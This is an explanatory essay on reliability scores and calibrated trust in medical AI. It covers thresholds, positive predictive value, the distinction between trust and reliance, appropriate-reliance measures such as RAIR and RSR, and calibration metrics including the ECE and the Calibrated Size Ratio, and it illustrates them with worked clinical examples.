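# Reliability scores, calibrated trust in medical AI, and whether that trust transfers to other domains

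## Deciding when to rely on a medical AI prediction

A reliability score is a number that estimates how likely a single AI prediction is to be correct. Researchers in medical informatics have taken up the idea because doctors use software that estimates whether a patient has a disease or will develop one, and its wrong predictions look the same on the screen as its right ones. Advocates argue that a score beside each prediction would help clinicians follow the software when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong. Researchers call this match between trust and actual reliability calibrated trust.

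Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, give an invented example. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, uses laboratory tests and MRI images to predict whether a patient has a tumour. It gives one patient a probability of 0.89, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so it classifies the patient as positive. A separate check then gives that classification a reliability of 0.7. (A cruder check might return only 1 for reliable or 0 for unreliable.) If the next step would be a biopsy, the doctor has to decide whether these two numbers justify it.

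### What the model takes in and puts out

The classifier in this example is a clinical prediction model, which uses a patient's values on a set of predictors, such as age, blood results or features of a scan, to estimate the probability of a particular outcome. Some of these models are regression equations, and others are neural networks or large collections of decision trees. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, mention QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, partly to decide who should get statins. They also mention CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, which gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 0.59 probability of death or severe disability within six months.

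That probability describes a group. If a model puts someone's risk of dying within five years at 0.3, about 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics should die in that time, but nobody knows whether this person will be one of them. Likewise, the 0.89 means that about 89 of 100 patients with the same test results and scan features should have a tumour, but only if the model's probabilities match what happens to patients.

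Turning a probability into a decision requires a threshold. The example uses the conventional 0.5. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues object that this cut-off is arbitrary and rarely matches the trade-offs doctors face. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines thresholds for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability, before surgery, that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery from a probability of 10% upwards, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range between 5% and 40%. At 5% a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40% up to three for every two.

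### What performance on a test set leaves out

Before anyone uses a model on new patients, researchers run it on a test set of patients whose diagnosis they already know. Van Calster and colleagues use a test set of 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of which were malignant. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX sorted the women as follows.

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: high risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
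| Model: low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classified correctly, here 414 plus 296 out of 894, or 0.79. Sensitivity is the share of malignant tumours that the model detected, here 414 out of 434, or 0.95. Positive predictive value is the share of high-risk classifications that were correct, here 414 out of 578, or 0.72.

Sensitivity is a poor guide at the bedside because it measures how often the model flags patients known to have the condition, and the doctor doesn't yet know the diagnosis. Positive predictive value is the probability that a patient flagged by the model has the condition, which is why Van Calster and colleagues consider it more clinically relevant. It also seems very close to what the doctor with the tumour patient wants to know, which is that flags of this kind are right 72% of the time.

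But the 72% comes from a group of women of whom almost half had cancer. Suppose the same model were used in a clinic where only one ovarian tumour in ten is malignant, and it still caught the same share of malignant tumours and cleared the same share of benign ones. Among 1,000 women, it would flag about 95 of the 100 malignant tumours and about 321 of the 900 benign ones. Its positive predictive value would fall to 23%, although the model is the same. Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is, so a program that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate where one person in a hundred is ill.

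Even in the original hospital, the positive predictive value is an average over all the patients the model flagged. A woman with an estimated probability of 0.11 and a woman with one of 0.95 are both among those 578 patients, so the same value, 0.72, applies to both. A model could be right nearly every time for one kind of patient and little better than chance for another, and a single figure for the whole test set would not show the difference. Nicora and colleagues add that a new patient may come from a population that the training data hardly covered, in which case performance on the test set may be a poor guide. The doctor cannot check the prediction against the true diagnosis, which is not yet known. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, makes the same criticism of accuracy and sensitivity.

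Nicora and colleagues consider it naive to use the model's own probability, such as the 0.89 for this patient, to decide how far to believe it, because that probability comes from the model whose correctness is in doubt and carries that model's biases. If the classifier learned from one make of scanner and the patient's images came from another, it will still return a probability, which may well be high. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A separate check is therefore needed, and the version that Nicora and colleagues favour compares the new patient with the patients in the training data.

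With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the prediction "positive" is correct exactly when the patient has a tumour. So if the reliability score of 0.7 in the example is a probability, it estimates the same thing as the 0.89, and a doctor who accepts it should now think a tumour is 70% likely. Whether that changes the doctor's decision depends on the threshold for acting. If a biopsy is worthwhile at 10%, the doctor would order one with either number. If the next step were a treatment so harsh that nobody would start it below 80%, the doctor would start it at 89% but not at 70%. A reliability score is useful when it changes the decision in this way, or when a low score leads the doctor to order another test.

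### The argument for reliability scores

The case for showing such scores to clinicians rests on four premises:

1. It is possible to estimate the reliability of a single prediction.
2. Users understand the estimate and believe it.
3. Their reliance follows it, so that they take the AI's advice more often when the score is high and less often when it is low.
4. Their decisions improve as a result.

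Most of the technical work is on estimating reliability. Cabitza's paper proposes measuring how often a model was right when its confidence was close to the present value, and Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *RelAI*, offer a tool for judging individual predictions after a hospital has started using a model. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, point out that any person belongs to an unlimited number of groups, and that the risk changes with the group one picks. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The paper is about disease risks, but the point applies equally to the 0.7, which is a frequency among cases that somebody has decided to count as similar. A well-chosen group of similar patients is still more informative than the whole test set, but a prediction has no single true reliability for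 the check to discover.

Both patients and doctors can find it hard to understand how reliable a prediction is. Riley and colleagues want prediction models to come with a statement of their uncertainty. They quote a relative of a patient with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, who had heard from a consultant that there was a "70% chance of survival" and later wondered how reliable that figure could have been. But they acknowledge that many people already find a plain risk difficult to interpret, that adding uncertainty can complicate it unnecessarily, and that some experts fear it will make patients anxious and erode their trust in doctors. They do not recommend showing it to every patient by default. Doctors have more training, but they too could easily mistake a reliability score of 0.7 for the software's overall accuracy. A doctor who understands the score may still doubt it because it comes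 from another piece of software.

A doctor may also believe a reliability score without acting on it. The doctor may accept that this "positive" is only 70% reliable and still order the biopsy, because the department biopsies every patient whose prediction is above 0.5.

The last premise can fail even when the other three hold. If the doctor sets the AI's prediction aside, they are left with their own judgement, which may be worse. Suppose the doctor alone is right six times in ten on scans of this kind. Rejecting a prediction that is right seven times in ten is then a mistake, even if 0.7 is low compared with the other scores on the list. Following the score improves decisions only if the doctor has something better to rely on when the score is low, such as a colleague or a further test.

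Evidence for one premise does not automatically support the next. For example, a paper can show that a score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones without showing how doctors respond to that score. A hospital could try to spare doctors from interpreting scores by having the software withhold any prediction that fails the reliability check, a design known as selective prediction. But doctors would then get no help from the software with the withheld cases, which may well be the difficult ones.

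### Reliability metadata or explanations

*Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026), a letter in *Computer Methods and Programs in Biomedicine*, gives the strongest recent statement of the argument. It argues against the conventional form of explainable AI (XAI), which regulators have encouraged. With conventional XAI, the system usually produces its output first and then generates a post-hoc explanation of what drove it. For the tumour patient, this might be a heat map over the MRI showing which regions raised the probability to 0.89.

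Cabitza and Parimbelli argue that a doctor deciding whether to act on a model's recommendation needs cues for judging it, and that an explanation of how the model works is not such a cue. They hold that physicians first need "reliability metadata", meaning indicators about both the system in general and the case at hand that help them assess each piece of advice. Their letter lists calibrated confidence scores, alerts for cases unlike the training data, and relevant reference cases.

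For the tumour patient, a calibrated confidence score would replace the raw 0.89 with a figure that matches how often such predictions are correct. An alert would warn the doctor if, say, the scan came from an unfamiliar machine, in which case the confidence score might not apply. Reference cases would show earlier patients with similar findings and known diagnoses, for the doctor to compare with the current patient. The combination is better than a bare 0.7 because the alert covers a situation in which the number is misleading, and the reference cases give the doctor other evidence to consider. Cabitza and Parimbelli expect such cues to help doctors adapt their reliance to the case and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's advice because it comes from a machine. They would redefine XAI as "eXtended and eXplorable AI", which a doctor can question and explore.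 *Never tell me the odds*, an earlier paper by Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), studies a similar approach, in which the system offers an explanation for each possible outcome instead of one explanation defending a single recommendation.

The letter's case against relying on explanations is convincing up to a point. An explanation can be clear and match everything a radiologist knows even when the prediction is wrong. For example, a heat map may highlight a lesion that turns out to be benign. Nicora and colleagues had already argued that explanations cannot by themselves establish whether a single prediction is reliable, but they also grant that explanations can expose artefacts that a model has wrongly learned to use. For example, a classifier might respond to a marker that technicians at one hospital put on the scans of patients they already suspect of having cancer. These scans would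 closely resemble the training data, so a check that compares new patients with that data might give them high reliability scores. A heat map that highlighted the marker would show that the classifier was using it.

Others defend explanations or want to combine them with confidence measures. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* revisits the criticisms of explanation techniques and argues that the techniques remain useful. Fan (2025) observes in *Position Paper* that explanations leave out how confident a prediction is, while confidence measures do not show intuitively where the doubt lies. Fan proposes methods that would explain the uncertainty itself. Kelly (2026) argues in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* that explanations get clinicians to engage with a system in the first place, but that the decision to deploy it should depend on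 evidence that it works. Kelly would hold developers to explicit promises, including that high-confidence predictions are usually correct and that uncertainty is visible when the model is unsure. If a model did not meet these promises, the health system would recalibrate or even suspend it.

None of this settles whether doctors shown reliability metadata behave as Cabitza and Parimbelli expect, which has to be tested in studies of doctors.

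### From one system to the next

Suppose the cues do work, and the doctor has learned from a year with the tumour classifier that a 0.7 from this system calls for a second look. The hospital then buys another program, which reads photographs of skin lesions and also prints a reliability score beside each result, and the first patient's result comes with a 0.7.

A doctor who has used one system for a year may well treat a 0.7 from a new system like the old 0.7, but the new number could come from a different calculation and from patients unlike those in this clinic. Even closely related models can differ considerably. Barreñada and colleagues argue that two models may be equally useful across a population yet give the same individual very different risks, often far enough apart to lead to opposite treatment recommendations. A good record with one system is therefore weak evidence about any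 single output of another. The doctor may have learned something more general during that year, such as a habit of checking the score before acting, which would be worth keeping. Or the doctor may simply have become more confident in medical software, whether or not the new program is reliable.

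## Trust, reliance and what it means for trust to be calibrated

Researchers distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and reliance. Trustworthiness is how well a system does what its users need. Trust is a user's expectation, held under uncertainty, that the system will be right or will help. Reliance is what the user does, which here means following the AI's advice or not. For example, a year with one program might increase a doctor's trust in medical software. That wouldn't tell us whether the doctor follows such software more often or whether the software deserves the trust.

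*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, gives one of the most cited accounts of the difference between trust and reliance. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. In its model, beliefs about a machine produce an attitude towards it, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention leads to action unless something prevents it, as often happens. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it.

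Lack of time can also produce reliance without trust. A doctor near the end of a night shift, with a full waiting room, may think a program is mediocre and want to study a chest X-ray properly, but still accept the program's report that it is clear and move on to the next patient. An observer who recorded only behaviour would conclude that this doctor trusts the program. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give an example without time pressure, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is the best option available. A client may also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

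Studies have also found such mismatches. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because it invents facts, reasons shallowly and is weak at mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, and relied less on human experts, whom they trusted more. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. It also cites research in which people said they trusted an AI system but didn't use it, which may happen when the technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high.

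### Trust or prediction

Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine. As Everett and colleagues summarise the argument, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill or sense of obligation, and software has neither. On this view, a person can rely on an AI system as they would on a chair, but what looks like trust is only a prediction about how the system will perform.

Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as social agents even if the philosophers are right about what trust is. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows that a psychologist who studied only predictions would miss part of people's attitude toward AI. It doesn't refute the philosophers' objection, since people could be confused about machines.

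Even if the objection is correct, it barely weakens the argument for reliability scores. If a doctor's trust is just a prediction that the AI will be right, calibrating it only requires comparing that prediction with how often the AI is right. Calibration is harder when trust includes more than a prediction. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. A program's accuracy cannot show how much moral trust it deserves. It makes more sense to place moral trust in the people who built the program and the hospital that bought it, and some critics fear that talk of trustworthy AI lets developers shift their responsibility onto the machine.

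### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See begin with cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a broken navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches what a machine can do.

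Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capability. A doctor who expects a program to be right 95% of the time when it manages 80% trusts it too much, and one who expects 60% trusts it too little. (The calibration of a score concerns only the number on the screen, whereas the calibration of trust also depends on the user.)

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a doctor uses three programs that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, but expects them to be right 75%, 78% and 81% of the time. These expectations are about right on average, but they span only six points, while the programs' accuracy spans 35. The doctor will rely too much on the worst program and too little on the best.

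Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or time. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows short-term changes, so a doctor would become more careful in the week the hospital replaced its scanner. When functional specificity is high, a person trusts each function or mode of a system according to how well it works, and when it is low, they have one level of trust for the whole system.

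In testing, ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had an overall accuracy of 79%, but its high-risk classifications were right 72% of the time and its low-risk ones 94% of the time. A doctor who applied the overall figure to every result would trust the high-risk results too much and the low-risk results too little, despite having the right opinion of the model as a whole.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, worry about a related failure, in which clinicians treat the absence of an alert as proof that the patient is safe. They imagine a program that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it flags something, the hospital can require radiologists to record their own opinion before they look at the AI's finding. When it reports nothing, there is no finding to question, so a radiologist may look less carefully and overlook one of the 5% of nodules that the program misses. The records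 would then show an ordinary human oversight. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and a hospital could avoid part of the problem by having radiologists read every scan before seeing any output. But trusting a program's alerts is different from trusting it when it gives none, and a doctor's experience with one may be a poor guide to the other.

Functional specificity also affects how much trust a doctor carries over to a new program. Trust in AI in general can extend to any program, but trust in one model's low-risk results for ovarian tumours gives no obvious reason to trust a program that assesses photographs of skin. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats it as reasonable to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others.

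Lee and See also give three bases for trust: performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A reliability score is information about performance in a single case, so it could give trust a specificity that an overall figure cannot.

### On average and case by case

Suppose an AI system is right for 80% of patients and a doctor knows this. The doctor's trust is calibrated on average, but the doctor can't tell from this figure alone which predictions to accept. If the doctor tries to match it by accepting a random 80% of the predictions, they would accept a correct prediction in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and reject a wrong one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so respond correctly 68% of the time. Accepting every prediction would raise this to 80%, because four out of five randomly rejected predictions are right.

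Schemmer and colleagues conclude that if an AI's errors have no pattern the user can detect, the user should always follow it if it performs better than they do overall, and never if it performs worse. Judging case by case helps only if something distinguishes the wrong predictions from the right ones.

A reliability score might supply that. Suppose half of the predictions have a reliability of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, which still averages 0.80, and the doctor alone is right 75% of the time on each half. A doctor who followed the AI on the high-scoring half and used their own judgement on the rest would be right 85% of the time. A doctor who instead followed it on a random half would be right only 77.5% of the time. Both accept the same number of predictions, so the difference comes entirely from which ones they accept.

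In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build a formal measure on this difference. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

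This helps explain why experiments seem to show that people should follow AI advice both more and less. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less. Both can be true of someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how good the AI is may need to see its accuracy on test cases, while people who know its accuracy but follow it in the wrong cases may need better information about each case or a stronger reason to pay attention. Reliability scores are meant to reduce discrimination loss, so a score that merely made doctors accept more predictions across the board would not serve its purpose, even if their results improved.

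### When to accept a prediction unchecked

A doctor who doubts a prediction can often check it, for instance by ordering another test or asking a colleague. Checking takes time and money, so it isn't worth doing every time.

Suppose that a check costs *c* and always finds the error if there is one, and that accepting a wrong prediction costs *L*. If the prediction has reliability *r*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *r*, so accepting it unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*L*. Checking costs *c* whatever the result. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

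(1 − *r*)*L* < *c*, which is the same as *r* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

If the loss from an error (*L*) is four times the loss from a check (*c*), the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If it is 20 times as large, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A prediction with a score of 0.9 passes the first threshold but not the second. Accepting it has an expected loss of 0.4*c* when *L* = 4*c*, which is less than the loss from a check, but 2*c* when *L* = 20*c*, which is twice the loss from a check. A program that marked every score of 0.9 or more in green would therefore mislead some of its users, even if the scores were perfectly accurate. ADNEX's low-risk classifications, which were right 94% of the time on average, would fall just short of the 0.95 threshold.

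*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) derives a more general rule for users who may make mistakes themselves. If a user working alone is right with probability *a*, the threshold becomes *a* − *c*/*L*. With *a* = 0.9 and *L* = 20*c*, it falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so the prediction with a score of 0.9 is now worth accepting. Two doctors may therefore both be right to treat the same score differently, because the one who is worse at the task gains less from doing it alone.

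Bansal and colleagues assume that the user is equally good at every case and that the score is accurate. The second assumption is more worrying for medicine. If predictions scored 0.9 were right only 70% of the time, accepting one would have an expected loss of 1.2*c* even when *L* = 4*c*, so the doctor should check it instead.

The rule also shows why a wrong prediction that a doctor accepted is weak evidence of bad judgement. A doctor who correctly accepts every prediction with a reliability of 0.97 will still accept three wrong ones in a hundred. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) recommends grading reliance by the strategy behind it rather than by its outcome. In one of its invented examples, two people classify images into 1,000 categories, and both can always tell when the AI is correct. Both would score almost perfectly if graded by outcome, yet one has an expected accuracy of 82%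 with the AI and the other 55%. Both accept the AI's correct answers, so the difference must come from the cases where it is wrong, when they know to reject its answer but still have to choose among the 999 other categories.

### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise. For a yes-or-no question there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. They leave out the four in which the person and the AI agree at first, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. The table shows the other four, with invented numbers for a doctor who reads 100 scans. The doctor and the AI agree on 70 of them, and both are wrong on ten of those.

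| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Doctor's final answer | Outcome | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 3 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Here it is 7 out of 10, or 70%. A perfect user would have 100% on both, while someone who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero.

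If the doctor leaves the other 70 answers alone, the final score is 79 out of 100. That is higher than the doctor's unaided 70 but one point below the AI's 80, because the doctor rejected good advice eight times and bad advice only seven times.

An older method counts how often people end up with the wrong answer when the AI was wrong. By that count, this doctor over-relied on the AI in 13 of 20 cases, or 65%, although in ten of them the AI only agreed with a mistake the doctor had already made. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the older method, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had been beneficial or detrimental. Over-reliance figures from different papers may therefore measure different things. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, though researchers have since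 applied RAIR and RSR to dermatologists.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it. With the highlighted words, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and RSR hardly changed. Raees and Papangelis, however, list explanations of this kind among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues also gave participants a trust questionnaire. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so the questionnaire alone would have shown no effect of the highlighting.

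Trust weakly predicted individual participants' behaviour. Those who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more of both its good and its bad advice. A high trust score therefore reflected a general willingness to follow the AI rather than skill in deciding when to follow it.

Trust questionnaires have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes work by McGrath and colleagues, who tested an established 12-item scale and developed a three-item version of it. Ratings on both changed when a system was made more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But the review warns that a high or low score cannot by itself show that a user has good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with the evidence and whether the user's actions suit the risk. Kahr and Bernstein's *Enough With Trust!*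 (2026) goes further, arguing that the field should stop treating trust as its default measure.

The link between ratings and behaviour is also unstable. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often overall, and trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Within each of the three groups, however, the correlation was negative, although in one it was too weak to rule out chance. The overall correlation may therefore reflect differences between the groups more than differences between people. Lee and See describe an experiment with automation of constant reliability, in which participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures (53.4%) than those who scored low (18.7%).

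RAIR and RSR also have a weakness, because measuring them requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice. People who have already worked through a case may be more attached to their own view, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. Doctors in a busy clinic often see the AI's output before they have formed an opinion, and may follow it more readily than they would in a two-step test.

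## What a reliability score says about a single prediction

The first premise in the case for reliability scores is that developers can estimate how likely a single prediction is to be correct. Several other quantities can be mistaken for this estimate because they also run from 0 to 1, and because terminology varies. Weather forecasters, for example, use "reliability" for what Nicora and colleagues call calibration.

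### Risk, confidence and uncertainty

The tumour patient's probability of 0.89 is a predicted risk. Model confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The answer here is "positive", so the confidence is also 0.89. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.11, the answer would be "negative" and the confidence would be 1 − 0.11, which is again 0.89, even though this patient's predicted risk is much lower.

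Confidence is harder to interpret when the threshold for a positive result isn't 50%. With the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours, a woman with a predicted risk of 15% counts as high-risk, even though her tumour has an 85% predicted probability of being benign. If her reliability score is the probability that "malignant" is correct, it should be about 15%. A surgeon who has chosen a 10% threshold has already decided that a 15% risk is worth operating on, so the low score isn't a reason to ignore the result, although a surgeon could easily take it as one.

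Uncertainty can come from noise in the data, which statisticians call aleatoric, or from a lack of knowledge about the best model, which they call epistemic. Even the best model can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, because two patients may have identical blood results and scan features when only one has a tumour. Epistemic uncertainty should grow when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. A predicted risk of 0.5 is compatible with either kind, because the model may have been trained on thousands of similar patients, half of whom had tumours, or on none.

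Barreñada and colleagues measured how large epistemic uncertainty can be. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in the random sample of patients used for training, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When the researchers also varied the modelling technique, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data, the average span with 10,000 training patients rose to 0.39. For one patient, the span covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

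On average, the varied models did just as well across the 100 patients. But for a typical patient, about 11% of the models gave a prediction on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority. The larger training sets were synthetic, and no single hospital would face all these variations at once. Still, a hospital normally sees the output of only one model, and the 0.89 on the screen doesn't show what an equally good model would have predicted.

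### Calibration and discrimination

Score calibration and discrimination describe how a score behaves across many predictions, so a doctor cannot judge either from one patient's score. A score is calibrated if about 89% of the predictions with a score of 0.89 are correct, and likewise for every other value. It discriminates well if correct predictions tend to have higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a reliability score, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that discriminates perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and an uninformative one has 0.5. Papers on clinical models usually report a different AUROC, which measures how well the predicted risk separates patients with the disease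 from patients without it. A model may separate patients well even when its confidence is a poor guide to which of its predictions are wrong.

A score can discriminate well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its score is 0.99 for every correct prediction and 0.98 for every wrong one. The score discriminates perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because predictions scored 0.98 are always wrong, and a doctor who took that score at face value would accept them. A developer who noticed the pattern could fix this by changing the 0.98 to 0.

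Poor discrimination is harder to repair. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that rescaling the scores doesn't change the AUROC if their order stays the same. Evidence about ranking also doesn't establish calibration. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* tested reliability scores on four biomedical tasks, mainly for how well they ranked predictions, which leaves open whether a score of 0.9 from these methods means that the prediction is 90% likely to be correct.

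### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort a test set's predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

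ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in a bin and *N* is the total. The table shows the calculation for an invented test set of 200 patients. The tumour classifier was right for 160 of them.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 50 | 0.60 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
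| 0.70–0.90 | 50 | 0.80 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 100 | 0.96 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.05, which means the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by five percentage points on average. Kelly lists a low ECE as one way developers can show that clinicians can rely on a model's probabilities.

But the result depends on the bins. Merging the two lower bins would give one bin of 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.69. The model was underconfident in one of the original bins and overconfident in the other, so these errors would almost cancel and the ECE would fall to 0.03, even though the model and the patients were the same. *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework* (Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza, 2023) criticises the ECE for this dependence and for not distinguishing overconfidence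 from underconfidence. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) adds that some methods adjust a model's scores within a set of bins and then evaluate the result on the same bins, which makes the method look better than it is.

Famiglini and colleagues also point out that researchers use the name ECE for two different calculations. One compares confidence with accuracy, as in the table, and the other compares predicted risk with how often patients have the disease. For example, an invented model gives 100 patients a tumour risk of 0.1 and another 100 a risk of 0.9. Twenty patients in the low-risk group and all 100 in the high-risk group have tumours. The model's confidence is 0.9 for all 200 patients, and it is right about 180 of them (80 + 100), or 90%, so its ECE for confidence is zero. Its ECE for risk is 0.1, because the tumour rate in both groups is ten percentage points higher than predicted.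 A doctor who relied on the ECE for confidence would expect one in ten negative results to be a missed tumour, but the actual rate is two in ten.

Even a score with no calibration error on either calculation may be useless. Suppose a developer replaced every confidence in the table with 0.80, the classifier's overall accuracy. All 200 predictions would fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.80, so the ECE for confidence would be zero. But the AUROC would be 0.5, because correct and wrong predictions would have the same score. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use this kind of flat score to show that a score can have a low ECE and give no information about individual cases. The original confidences had a worse ECE, 0.05, but were much more useful, because a doctor could learn from them that predictions below 0.70 were wrong 36% of the time and those above 0.90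 only 9%.

### Overconfidence that the measure can hide

Martin-Maroto and colleagues also object that the ECE counts a difference of five points equally at every level of confidence. In the top bin of the table, an average confidence of 0.96 implies four errors among 100 predictions, but there were nine. In the bottom bin, the average confidence implies 20 errors among 50 predictions, and there were 18. These discrepancies, 0.05 and 0.04, are similar in the ECE, but the first is much worse for a doctor deciding which predictions to accept unchecked, because the most confident predictions had more than twice the expected number of errors.

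Their alternative, the Calibrated Size Ratio, gives each wrong prediction a weight of 1/(1 − confidence), adds up the weights and divides by the total number of predictions. An error at a confidence of 0.60 counts as 2.5, and one at 0.96 counts as 25. If the scores are calibrated, the ratio should be close to 1. Treating every prediction in the table as if it had its bin's average confidence gives

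(18 × 2.5 + 13 × 5 + 9 × 25) / 200 = 335 / 200 ≈ 1.7.

A calibrated model would therefore have needed about 335 predictions, rather than 200, to make these errors. The nine errors in the top bin account for two thirds of those 335 predictions.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that the Calibrated Size Ratio can be arbitrarily large even when the ECE is tiny. Among 1,000 predictions, a single error can add at most 0.001 to the ECE, however confident the model was. If its confidence was 0.999999, that error alone adds 1,000 to the ratio. A low ECE therefore doesn't rule out extreme overconfidence, but the ratio may exaggerate the practical danger. A doctor would probably treat confidences of 0.999 and 0.999999 much the same, but an error at 0.999999 adds a thousand times as much to the ratio.

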